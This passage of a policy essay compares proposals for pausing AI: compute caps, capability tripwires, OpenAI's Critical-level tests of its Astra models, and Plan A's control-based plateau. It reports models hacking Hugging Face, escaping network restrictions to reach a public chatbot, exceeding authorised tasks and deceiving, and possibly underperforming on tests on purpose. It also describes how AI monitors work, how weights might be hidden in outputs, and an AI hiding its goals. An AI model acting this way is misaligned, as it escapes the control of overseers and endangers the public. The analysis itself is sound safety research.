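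Aguirre worries that tools could replace the team of chemists that someone with bad intentions would have to hire. He wants strong restrictions on releasing open weights, and he expects any ability that developers create to spread eventually, because software is useful and easy to copy. He says people can probably manage the risks of tools "if there is will and coordination to do so", provided the tools stay about as capable as the best systems of 2025, when he wrote. His limit of 10²⁷ FLOP does not ensure this, since developers have gone far beyond those systems. His plan therefore depends on safeguards and release restrictions to prevent misuse.

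The boundary around tools has also become harder to draw. Aguirre notes that pushing hard on any one of the three properties tends to strengthen the others, and that a very capable general system may be easy to make autonomous. By his definitions, the leading models of 2026 probably have all three properties. They work alone on long tasks, do many kinds of work, and match experts in several fields, so the products that businesses now rely on most would need the government approval he designed for AGI.

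### How fast a limit wears away

Because training methods keep improving, a fixed limit on operations allows better models every year. If methods improve by a factor g each year, a run of L operations t years from now will match a run of L × gᵗ operations today. The MIRI researchers use an estimate of threefold a year. A newer estimate, from Ho and colleagues' *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), is about sixfold. The table shows how many operations it would take today to match a run of 10²⁴ operations in later years.

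| Years from now | Threefold progress a year | Sixfold progress a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ | 6 × 10²⁴ |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ | 3.6 × 10²⁵ |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10²⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁶ |
| 5 | 2.4 × 10²⁶ | 7.8 × 10²⁷ |

After three years, the two estimates differ by a factor of eight. If progress is sixfold a year, MIRI's limit would in less than four years allow a more capable system than Aguirre's limit allows today.

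A treaty body could cut the limit every year to keep capability constant. The annual cut would have to be two-thirds if progress is threefold a year, or five-sixths if it is sixfold. After three years, a limit of 10²⁴ operations would have fallen to 3.7 × 10²² at the slower rate or 4.6 × 10²¹ at the faster one. Sixteen H100s could do a run of 4.6 × 10²¹ operations in three and a half days, so inspectors would have to look for chips that a small company could keep in an office.

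The MIRI researchers therefore also want to ban research that makes general AI more capable or reduces the computing needed to train it. They would still allow research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models. They acknowledge that banning research is normally a bad idea, but they think a limit on computing cannot last without such a ban. Progress also comes in jumps. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, close to two years of ordinary progress. Such a jump could leave inspectors with little warning.

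The MIRI researchers think the ban is enforceable because few people have the relevant skills. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom probably only a few hundred are critical. Governments could interview these researchers, track where they work and protect whistleblowers. But a completely new approach to AI might need only a few researchers and ordinary computers, and the MIRI researchers admit that this would be much harder to detect.

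Even a partly effective ban would help a lot. If it slowed progress to a quarter of its usual pace, ten years would bring only two and a half years' worth. Progress that is normally threefold a year would then multiply what 10²⁴ FLOP can do by 16 over the decade instead of 59,000, and sixfold progress would multiply it by 88 instead of 60 million. Nobody knows how well such a ban would work, but its effectiveness matters far more to the outcome than whether the limit starts at 10²⁴ or 10²⁵ FLOP.

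Without a ban, both estimates of progress may be too low. If the doubling in pace that METR found at Anthropic applied fully to training methods, threefold yearly progress would become ninefold, and after three years 10²⁴ operations would do what 7.3 × 10²⁶ do now. This is an upper estimate, because some of the doubling must come from more computing. But thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks much of the acceleration comes from using computing more efficiently.

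### What a limit of 10²⁷ would have stopped

AI companies usually keep the size of their training runs secret. In December 2026, however, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released that year took under 10²⁶ FLOP to train and that many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report. The figure includes the training that follows pretraining, according to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) on the forum LessWrong. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which contains the disclosure, mainly discusses whether companies could use a model's skill at predicting text to limit progress, an idea Kaplan has doubts about.

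A limit of 10²⁷ would therefore have stopped none of these models, and the largest could have used ten times as much compute and still been legal. Kaplan said only "most", so there may be exceptions. In the same LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶, also under the limit. He says Anthropic has put off its next very large run until January 2027, and he expects it to take about 1.5 × 10²⁷. If he is right, Aguirre's limit would affect Anthropic for the first time in 2027.

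Less is known about other companies, but a run of 10²⁷ would have been a poor use of chips until recently. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and would have needed at least 200,000 of them for such a run. He thought tying up so many for months would be "pretty irresponsible", because OpenAI also needs chips to serve customers and run experiments.

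Aguirre chose 10²⁷ FLOP to prevent superintelligence, so his limit has not failed just because it would have allowed the models of 2026. But it would also allow much stronger ones. If training becomes three to six times more efficient each year, a run within the limit could achieve in two years what now takes 9 × 10²⁷ to 3.6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. That is 30 to 120 times Nesov's guess for Fable 5, and the upper end is about as large as the past increase in compute from one GPT model to the next. Nobody can say whether a model that much stronger would be superintelligent, but a limit meant to rule out superintelligence should leave a wider margin.

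Kaplan's figures also weaken Aguirre's liability rules. A model trained with less than a tenth of the maximum compute, or with less than some lower amount that lawmakers choose, would be exempt from the strictest liability. A threshold of a tenth would be 10²⁶, and most of the Claude models of 2026 would be exempt, however autonomous and capable they were. Lawmakers would have to set the threshold much lower to cover them.

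Smaller runs are also easier to hide. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data centre with 10,000 H100s, are unsure about one with 1,000, and expect real difficulty below 100. At half speed, 10,000 H100s perform 10²⁶ operations in about four months. If 10²⁶ operations are enough to train a model like most of the Claude models of 2026, a group that wanted to build one secretly in that time would need a data centre that agencies could probably find. Once methods had improved tenfold, it would need only 1,000 chips. Methods would improve that much in about two years if they got three times better each year, and in a year and four months if they got six times better.

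backslashN thinks this is bad news for the AI Futures Project's Plan A, which would make improvements in training methods public, on the assumption that inspectors watch every cluster large enough to exploit them. If smaller clusters are enough, publishing the methods helps people with unmonitored chips, and another commenter concludes that the pause could not last as long. Nesov replies that the danger depends on how much computing the most harmful abilities need. He guesses that even with the newest methods, a model as capable as Fable 5 would still take about 10²⁶ FLOP. His reply is reasonable for now, but it would lose force as methods improved unless the deal also slowed research.

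Hard limits also favor the companies that train most efficiently, since they can build more capable models with the same compute. Every developer would therefore have a reason to move more researchers to efficiency work, which would make the limit ineffective sooner. MIRI's proposed ban on such research addresses this problem, while Aguirre's plan would have its agency keep lowering the limit.

Anthropic now wants a lower threshold in laws that use training compute to decide which models to regulate. When it supported SB 53, California's AI safety law, it described 10²⁶ FLOP as a starting point. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, says the company has recommended 10²⁵ since June 2026, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*. He said relying on 10²⁶ alone had left the Hugging Face hack outside the rules. He believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than most rivals,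 so he expects the lower threshold to cover more of its models than of theirs, which he thinks is reasonable.

McCandlish's threshold would bring a model under regulation, whereas Aguirre's and MIRI's limits would forbid it. A threshold that misses some dangerous models does less damage if it only triggers oversight, because regulators can add other triggers. McCandlish wants regulators to also consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research.

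## Stopping when a model passes a test for dangerous abilities

A pause can begin when a model is found to have a particular dangerous ability, whereas a limit on training compute applies before anyone knows what a model can do. Companies train models and test each one, halt development if they find such an ability, and resume once they have shown that their safeguards are good enough. The stopping point therefore differs between dangers and rises as safeguards improve.

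### From conditional pauses to tripwires

The anonymous researcher who debated David Manheim in 2023 called this a conditional pause. One of the researcher's examples was autonomous replication, an AI's ability to copy itself and keep running without human help. A company would have to pause once its model could do, say, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. The company could continue only after showing that the danger would not arise.

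The researcher preferred stopping when a model passes a test for dangerous abilities to banning anything stronger than GPT-4. A later pause gives safety researchers stronger models to study, and clearer evidence of danger should make people willing to keep it going longer. A rule against building very dangerous systems can also win more support than a rule against building better ones, since nobody has to give up what they already do. The researcher conceded that a blanket ban is simpler, harder to game and less likely to come too late, but thought a cautious trigger could make the risk of a late pause tiny.

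Holden Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023) is a more reluctant defence. Karnofsky would have wanted an immediate worldwide pause if everyone had shared his views. Since they did not, he backed "responsible scaling policies", in which a company commits itself to protective measures for each level of ability and to pausing if it cannot meet them. People who thought the dangers were small or distant could still accept such commitments, and he expected governments to end up with stricter rules. He disclosed that he is married to Anthropic's president and so has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI. He also pointed out that if somebody steals the weights of a model that has passed any test as safe, later improvements in fine-tuning and tools could make it dangerous.

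A year later, for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, he worked out what the triggers might be. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) defines tripwires as abilities that could pose a serious risk of catastrophe and would therefore require strong, possibly costly protections. If the protections were not ready, the developer would delay release or development. He chose them by five criteria:

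- There is a plausible threat. If companies widely released a model with this ability and no special protections, society would face a danger it does not face already.
- The protections are hard to put in place. If a cheap, quick fix exists, companies can apply it as soon as the danger seems possible.
- The damage could be very high, with a real chance of a catastrophe costing over $100 billion or a substantial chance of one costing over $10 billion.
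- The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
- The ability might emerge fairly soon.

The damage criterion excludes many ordinary harms. AI might help fraudsters, for example, but banks would probably improve their fraud detection before the losses became enormous. In principle, Karnofsky wants the expected damage that protections prevent to outweigh their drawbacks, including delays to useful applications.

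He ended up with six tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons: guiding a non-expert through making and releasing one, and helping a moderately resourced state make far more damaging ones. Two concern hacking: greatly strengthening such a state's cyber operations, and greatly speeding up the discovery or use of valuable software flaws. The other two are making professional persuasion much more cost-effective, and automating or dramatically speeding up AI research.

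Karnofsky also proposed "limit evals", the hardest tests anyone could run in practice. In one, a model would guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making a weapon of mass destruction. A model that fails much easier tests is probably far from the tripwire. If a model passes the hardest test, testers can no longer rule out the dangerous ability, and the developer should act as if the model has it. The 153-person laboratory trial of mid-2025 models resembles such a test. It took eight weeks, about as long as the gap between Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5.2, so a company that waited for such a trial before each release would release models at most half as often.

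### Calculating the harm

Karnofsky's dollar figures were rough judgments. Anterola and colleagues tried to put every company's triggers on one scale, so that outsiders could check whether a model had crossed a common threshold. For misuse, the scale measures expected harm (attempts × chance of success × damage) minus the harm the same kind of attack would do without AI.

Suppose, with invented figures, that criminals try one kind of attack 1,000 times a year, succeed 5% of the time and do $200,000 of damage per success. The yearly harm is $10 million. If AI raises the number of attempts to 1,500 and the success rate to 8%, the yearly harm rises to $24 million, and AI accounts for $14 million of it.

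The researchers treat an attack as a chain of steps. Where the attacker has more than one way to complete a step, they calculate the chance that at least one works. If phishing works 30% of the time, exploiting a software flaw works 20% of the time, and the two are independent, at least one will work 44% of the time (1 − 0.7 × 0.8). Finally, the researchers add up the results for all the kinds of attack and apply their multiplier for how the model is released.

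They start from an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year, with a plausible range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They estimate that public access to a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would add about $68 billion, or 14%. They compare this with the $1 billion that California's SB 53 uses to define a catastrophe. To keep the added cost below $1 billion, a company would have to cut the model's exposure to about 1.5% of its level under full public access.

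The comparison is shaky because the law's $1 billion refers to a single incident, whereas about $50 billion of the $68 billion is a year of common crime such as phishing and email fraud. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch and treat the $1 billion as a rough reference. They also leave out AI's help to defenders. The total would fall to $31 billion if defensive AI prevented three-quarters of the added common crime, and to $18 billion if it prevented all of it.

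Since most of the inputs are guesses, the researchers are confident only that the harm from public access to such a model would exceed $1 billion. That is 0.2% of the estimated baseline, so much weaker models would probably exceed it too. The calculation shows how a company's safeguards could be audited, but it's a poor guide to whether the benefits of a halt would outweigh its drawbacks.

### A threshold for hacking

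The hacking trigger that Anterola and colleagues propose uses TLO, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, and does not depend on the dollar figures. A developer would have to strengthen its safeguards as soon as its model completed the whole attack within 100 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. No model released before 2026 had met that condition.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed |
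|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 (with 10 million tokens) | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

A threshold of any success at all is harder to dispute than one of 5% or 10%, but a single lucky run could cross it. To prevent this, the researchers require the lower end of the confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. This does not work, because a single success always lifts the lower end above zero. One success in ten attempts, for example, gives an interval that starts at about 0.25%.

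The opposite mistake, concluding that a model lacks an ability it has, is more dangerous. A model that succeeds in 5% of attempts has a 60% chance of failing ten attempts in a row, and testers would need 59 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed. Performance on this test also keeps rising as models use more tokens, so a model that fails with 100 million tokens might succeed for a criminal group willing to pay for more.

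The researchers suggest higher thresholds for models that find and exploit unknown flaws on their own, and for models that break into well-defended targets without help. Automated systems have arguably passed the first threshold for open-source software, where one project reports 203 confirmed, previously unknown flaws.

In April 2026, OpenAI judged that GPT-5.5 had reached the "High" level of hacking ability in its safety framework, added safeguards and opened a programme for trusted users. Mythos Preview completed the simulated attack three times as often but triggered nothing in Anthropic's policy, because Anthropic had dropped hacking from its list of thresholds in February. Anthropic now restricts access to its Mythos models voluntarily, and could decide not to for the next one.

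### Why biology has no number

For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues describe what a threshold would need but do not set one. They divide an attack into six stages, from planning to evading detection. AI mainly helps with the stages that depend on information, so, as on the CSIS ladder, a lack of practical skill can cap the danger. If a group's planning already works 80% of the time, AI that made planning perfect would raise the group's overall chances of success by only a quarter. If the group gets through a practical stage only 1% of the time, its overall chances would still be below 1%.

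That is reassuring only while the practical stages remain hard. The researchers think laboratory automation and AI design tools are making them easier, and some stages can be completed in several ways, which makes failure less likely.

Nobody can check such estimates against experience, because sophisticated biological attacks have been almost nonexistent in modern times. Hacking, by contrast, leaves breach reports and records of software flaws. The researchers also found no biology test that covers the whole process, is hard enough for current models and has been accepted by several companies. Anthropic's uplift trials come closest. In those trials, Claude Opus 4 made people's plans 1.82 times as good and Opus 4.5 made them 1.97 times as good, just under the twofold improvement that Anthropic used as a warning level. Anthropic then judged the newer Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus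 4.5. That dip may not reflect a real drop in ability, because the trials were small and a model that recognises a test may do worse on purpose.

Without a good test, companies rely on written descriptions of dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic wrote that "many models already" had crossed its threshold for new kinds of weapon, if the threshold was read literally. It considered that reading too literal and planned to revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but a company that can decide what its threshold meant after testing a model is free to continue development.

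### A threshold for automated AI research

AI that speeds up AI research has no single victim or method of attack, so Anterola and colleagues measure the pace of progress instead of harm. OpenAI's threshold is producing a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Anthropic's is a doubling of the pace, measured over a year, that is plausibly due to automation. Anterola and colleagues propose a common threshold of progress at least five times as fast as the past trend for at least three months.

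The two companies' thresholds can represent the same amount of extra progress. A company that works at double speed for a year gains one extra year of progress. A company that works at five times the normal speed gains four extra months every month, so it gains an extra year in three months.

The researchers measure the pace of progress with Epoch AI's capability index. On Anthropic's own version of the index, Opus 4.5 scored 145 in November 2025 and Mythos Preview scored 161 in April 2026, 134 days later. That is a gain of about 44 points a year, compared with 16 in the earlier trend, so progress was 2.7 times as fast, which is below the threshold.

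But a company that worked at three times the normal pace for two years would gain four extra years of progress without ever crossing the common threshold. METR estimates that Anthropic's pace has doubled, which may already be enough to meet Anthropic's own version. The common threshold is therefore much weaker than Anthropic's in the case that now seems most likely, a large and lasting acceleration that stays below fivefold. It would also come late, because by the time anyone could confirm three months at five times the normal pace, the company would have made as much progress as it normally would in 15 months.

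### What companies have promised

In December 2025, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reported that nine of twelve published company policies promised to halt deployment if a dangerous ability appeared before the protections were ready. Eight of the twelve promised to halt development under the same condition.

The wording of these policies is often weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the same number of policies on 65 criteria, many of them borrowed from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" about major steps like pausing development, and it was unclear who could make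 the final decision. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. The scores measure written policies, and a company may behave better or worse than its policy.

OpenAI has changed the wording of its policy. Its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from December 2023, allowed further development of a model only if its risk was "high" or lower with safeguards in place. The second version, from April 2025, has two thresholds. A model at the "High" level needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level also needs them during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations and the company's leaders decide.

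Zach Stein-Perlman's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* (2025) objects that the company never specified how sure it had to be that the safeguards worked, so the policy "isn't much of a commitment". Fortune (2025) reported that, under the policy, OpenAI "may adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. A company with such a clause could lower its requirements to match those of its least careful competitor.

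The law adds little for now. SB 53 lets California fine a developer up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but vague promises are hard to break, and a developer that removes a threshold is no longer bound by it. OpenAI published a companion document for SB 53 and the European rules in May 2026, but OpenAI (2026) describes the 2025 framework as still the foundation of its approach.

### Two tests at OpenAI

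In August 2026 a model reached Critical, the highest level of OpenAI's framework, for the first time. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, a model still in development. The company paused the work on Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the slowdown and that OpenAI had told the White House about the delay.

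An accident did more to stop training than the test did. After its models hacked Hugging Face in July, OpenAI halted one type of training on its newest models for two weeks, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It kept its largest planned training run on hold for longer and began to monitor its models much more closely. The monitoring uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored.

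On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level and declared its safeguards sufficient for release. The large run had restarted on 28 August. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 recent flaws, and Astra found two previously unknown flaws during that test. It refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for the previous model. In a simulation based on the Hugging Face incident, the previous model went after forbidden targets 56% of the time and Astra never did.

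OpenAI therefore followed its rule, at least formally, and doing so delayed it by a few weeks. But the company chose the tests, ran many of them itself and decided that the results were good enough. An outside tester, the UK AI Security Institute, found the released model, GPT-6 Astra, more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

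On 20 September an OpenAI research model in training got around its network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the run continued for about another two and a half hours, Mint reports. In August, OpenAI had said that staff should pause such activity if they could not rule out a false alarm within 30 minutes. After the incident, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. OpenAI has since built a control that can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds.

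Eight days after the incident, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* adds that the model did worse on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said OpenAI had wanted the model to give up less easily on hard tasks, but a more persistent model is also more likely to overstep its limits.

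The decision shows that a leading company will give up a planned launch over safety, on the eve of its developer conference. It's weaker evidence that capability triggers constrain companies, because no published threshold forced it. GPT-6.1 Astra failed a behaviour standard that OpenAI sets and judges itself, and could have lowered without breaking its framework. Shelving the model also stopped only its release, and by December OpenAI was selling GPT-6.2 Astra.

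OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stricter process, in which a model needs a safety review before internal use and another before release. This is closer to the anonymous researcher's 2023 proposal, except that the developer still does its own reviews.

### What a trigger does to the trade-off

A trigger can reduce misuse without holding back everything else, if tests find the dangerous ability in time and safeguards then work. If tests catch the ability in time 80% of the time and safeguards then stop 90% of the misuse, together they remove 72% of it. In the first worked example, misuse harm at the middle level would fall from 9 to about 2.5, and the benefit would stay at 30. If each were 50% effective, they would remove a quarter of the misuse.

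Safeguards may have to be more than 90% effective. Astra failed to refuse 8.5% of the attempts to trick it. If harm were proportional to those attempts, OpenAI's other protections would have to stop more than four-fifths of what remained to reach the 1.5% that Anterola and colleagues calculate. That is a demanding target, though the comparison is crude because attackers can keep trying and one success may do more damage than a thousand others.

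How much benefit is lost depends on how a company meets the target. According to the researchers' figures, as of June 2026, only keeping the most advanced models inside the company clearly met it. Limiting access to vetted users might also meet it, if audits showed that the vetting and monitoring worked. A government that enforced the target would let development continue but deny most people the best models, including many who would use them to fix software. For the public, the effect would be much like a pause at an earlier capability level.

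Hacking skill is hard to separate from general programming skill, so OpenAI's hold on its largest run in August also delayed whatever else that run would have improved. The loss was small because the hold was short. If safeguards against some danger took five years to develop, the same rule would amount to a five-year pause on general AI.

Open-weight developers would face that problem immediately, because anyone who downloads a model can remove its safeguards. To comply with the hacking threshold, they would have to keep the weights of any model that crossed it private. If they released those weights anyway, a halt on releases by the leading companies would give defenders a head start of only a few months.

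Testing also carries a risk that a ceiling on compute avoids, because a model has to be built and run before anyone can find out that it is dangerous. The Hugging Face hack began during a test for dangerous abilities.

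## Stopping at the level of top human experts

The fullest proposal for stopping at this level is Plan A, which the AI Futures Project recommends in *AI 2040*. The project calls it "the least bad plan we currently know of". The United States and China would agree to develop AI slowly and in the open. AI would reach the level of top human experts after about five years, and both countries would hold it there while researchers worked on alignment. Superintelligence would follow about five years later. Thomas Larsen, a member of the project, says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the change should take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

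This plan would pause AI at a high level of capability, since top-expert-dominating AI would be at least as good at AI research as the best human researchers. A company with such AI could start an intelligence explosion at any time, so only the agreement would keep AI at that level.

### How the deal would work

Daniel Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that the plan's most important principle is that countries stop AI from improving AI at full speed. Companies would also publish their training methods and the records of their research data centres, though customers' conversations would stay private. Without secret research or an intelligence explosion, companies in other countries could catch up, which he sees as the best protection against a monopoly. If the deal broke down, countries would destroy the computing power they had built since it began.

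In the scenario, development stops for about six months in 2029 while the two governments set up inspections. It resumes under a capability ceiling that both countries raise at the same rate. AI reaches expert level in the mid-2030s instead of 2030, and a second halt begins, which can last until alignment is solved. Each country regulates its own companies, rather than leaving this to a single world regulator, but it sees what the others allow and argues with them about it.

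A ceiling like this works only if both governments know where the chips are. Scott Alexander, a blogger who wrote some of the scenario's text, explains in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that only a few companies can design or make advanced AI chips, and that most existing chips sit in data centres the size of small cities. The project estimates that inspectors could find 98.5% of them. Governments would move these chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could enter. Alexander thinks the monitoring technology is one to two years from being ready, and Rodriguez and Cox report that it would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of a new data centre.

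The missing 1.5% limits how much the two countries can slow down. The AI Futures Project assumes that a secret project would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips. Without a deal, companies would have about 100 million for research alone in 2029, or 200 times as many. Alexander says the secret project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. Treaties also tend to break down over time. New START, which limited US and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Kokotajlo recalls that the team's modelling gave a best length of around ten years for the pause.

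The deal in the scenario begins in 2029, which may be too late, because in July Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of AI research was the end of 2028. He said then that he wished the scenario had shown the United States regulating its own companies first, because a breakthrough could come while diplomats were still talking.

The team does not expect governments to adopt the plan. Kokotajlo says its members put the chance at 5% to 20%. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, gives their range as 3% to 15% and objects that a scenario meant to test a policy cannot simply assume the political change the policy depends on. This objection to the scenario is fair, but it applies to every international stopping point, including an immediate one.

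### What life at the plateau might be like

At the plateau, AI stops getting smarter, but companies keep making copies of it. Kokotajlo treats AI at this level as a second workforce that grows as fast as factories can make chips and robots. He expects it to double once or twice a year, while the human population grows by a percent or two.

As an illustration, suppose human work amounts to 100 units, AI adds 1 unit at first, and the AI workforce doubles twice a year. If output is proportional to total work, the economy grows like this:

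| Year | AI work | Total work | Growth over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
| 1 | 4 | 104 | 3% |
| 2 | 16 | 116 | 12% |
| 3 | 64 | 164 | 41% |
| 4 | 256 | 356 | 117% |

In the scenario, economic growth is ordinary until the AI workforce is about as large as the human one, then rises to about 85% a year in 2032–33. Governments decide that this is dangerously fast and use tradable permits for chips and robots to limit growth to about one doubling a year. They pay the permit revenue to citizens as a dividend. The share of Americans with jobs falls from 62% in 2027 to 8% by 2036–37. World output grows about 200-fold over the 2030s.

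If these forecasts are even roughly right, stopping at the level of top human experts does not give up most of the benefits. Alexander expects a cure for cancer by 2035 under the plan, and argues that growth under the slowdown his side proposes would be much faster than most of its critics imagine it would be without one. The plan also eventually goes on to superintelligence, so it would only delay the benefits that require it.

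The forecast depends on AI being able to do nearly everything. Suppose people have to do some fixed share of the work behind every product, because of the law, customers' tastes or the limits of machines. Once everyone does only that work, output cannot rise further. If the share is 10%, output can grow tenfold at most. A 200-fold rise requires a share of no more than half a percent.

Most of the plateau's benefit comes in the last stretch before AI can do everything. A treaty that stopped AI a little lower, when it could do 90% of the work, would allow a tenfold rise at most. That would still be an enormous gain, but negotiators would be under great pressure to raise the ceiling a little more.

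Several critics think the growth figures are too high. A reader who has worked in factories commented on the project's announcement that even folding sheet metal is extremely hard for machine learning, and that permits and supplies would delay new plants for years. The project replied that these bottlenecks are real but not severe enough to prevent the projected growth, and that companies close to automating AI research are probably also close to building capable robots. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, thezvi calls the projections overly optimistic but thinks the plan would still work if growth were much slower.

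The critics are more persuasive about the speed of growth than about its direction. Ten years at the plateau would make the world 2.6 times as rich at 10% annual growth, compared with 1.2 times at 2%. The obstacles they describe would also slow the benefits of superintelligence, at least at first, so these obstacles are a weak reason to hurry past the plateau.

The dollar figures are harder to believe. According to Alexander, the dividend rises from $25,000 a person in 2033 to $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. That is a 64-fold increase in two years, whereas an economy that doubles every year would grow fourfold in the same time. The scenario ties the dividend to the production of computing power, so the dividend is a poor guide to how well people would live.

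People might also not want this kind of life. Kokotajlo expects the wealth to be popular but the social change to be "very bewildering and scary". In the scenario, foreigners also receive a smaller dividend than Americans, though Kokotajlo would like the two to be equal in the long run. One reader who broadly admired the scenario would still rather stop as soon as possible and let the AI of 2026 spread through the economy over 50 to 100 years. That reader thinks no amount of goods would compensate most people for the new problems. Anyone who agrees would value the plateau's benefits much less than the growth figures imply.

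### Misuse by people with expert AI

Kokotajlo ranks misuse last among the five big problems he expects from advanced AI, and admits that his answer to it is perhaps the least satisfying. Under his proposal, models would refuse harmful requests. Companies would publish their research but keep their weights private, so criminals could use the models only through the companies' services and could not remove the refusals. Governments would invest heavily in defences. He thinks these measures would make most misuse manageable, but that biological weapons may give attackers an advantage that defenders cannot overcome.

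AI at this level would remove obstacles that now limit misuse. In the laboratory trial of mid-2025 models, beginners failed largely because they lacked practical skill. At the plateau, AI would know as much as the best virologists and robots would be doing physical jobs, so a terrorist with access to both would have the knowledge and the practical skill. Misuse risk would probably be much higher at the plateau than it is now, and if it levels off at all, it does so at or above the level of top experts.

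In the scenario, governments also guard against misuse by confining AI-driven growth to special economic zones, which all parties to the deal monitor closely. Alexander gives the example of somebody using cancer-cure technology to make a biological weapon or mirror life. The attacker would have to get advanced equipment out of a zone or work inside one without anyone noticing. This protection is likely to be more reliable than refusals because laboratories and robots are much harder to copy than software.

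The plan's openness works against these protections. One reader pointed out that people could use newly published methods to improve existing open-weight models. The project has replied to similar worries that publishing makes companies less willing to pay for research, because their rivals would benefit at once. One of its members, Romeo Dean, has since agreed that most of the slowdown has to come from regulation. But these answers are about how fast methods improve, and a criminal could still use the methods that companies have already published.

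In the terms of the worked examples, Plan A accepts a large M at the middle level and depends on a very large B to support defences. The halt lasts for years, so defenders would have to succeed every year.

### Controlling AI that may want to escape

The team's safety case for the plateau relies on control, which means preventing AI from doing serious harm even if it does not share human goals. As Alexander describes it, AI would run in data centres where guards search people for storage devices and connections are so slow that sending out a model's weights would take decades. AIs from other companies and countries would watch everything each AI did and report anything suspicious to human monitors. Experts would keep attacking the defences to find weaknesses, and companies would keep using models that reason in readable text.

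Researchers would then use these AIs, under guard, to work on alignment. The first goal would be an AI honest enough not to fake the research. Alexander says billions of such AIs could put tens of billions of researcher-years into the problem.

The slow connections would be hard to combine with a booming economy. Suppose a model's weights take up 10 terabytes. Sending them out over 20 years would require only about 16 kilobytes, or roughly 2,600 words of text, a second. A data centre running millions of AI workers would have to send out far more than that just to deliver their work. The monitors could not rely on a slow connection alone, so they would have to detect weights hidden in ordinary answers.

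If an AI escaped, people would try to bargain with it before treating it as an enemy. The reviewer in *Plan A by AI 2040* thinks such deals are worth trying, but asks why anyone expects the AIs of 2035 to keep their promises and whether those AIs will have enough continuity for a promise to mean anything.

Even if governments carried out the plan, Kokotajlo gives it about a 15% chance of total catastrophe, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. That figure includes the final step to superintelligence, so the risk of pausing at expert level alone should be lower. He thinks the most likely failure is that regulators approve a dangerous AI because they wrongly believe it is safe, probably early in the deal, when they have little experience. A misaligned AI that understood its situation could also hide its goals until it no longer needed to. If control clearly would not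 work at expert level, the project would stop at a lower level.

He thinks the alternative is far worse, because under present race conditions AI would more likely than not turn on people. Someone who puts that risk at 5% has no reason to accept the plan's 15%, but would presumably also put the plan's risk lower.

### Shutting down instead

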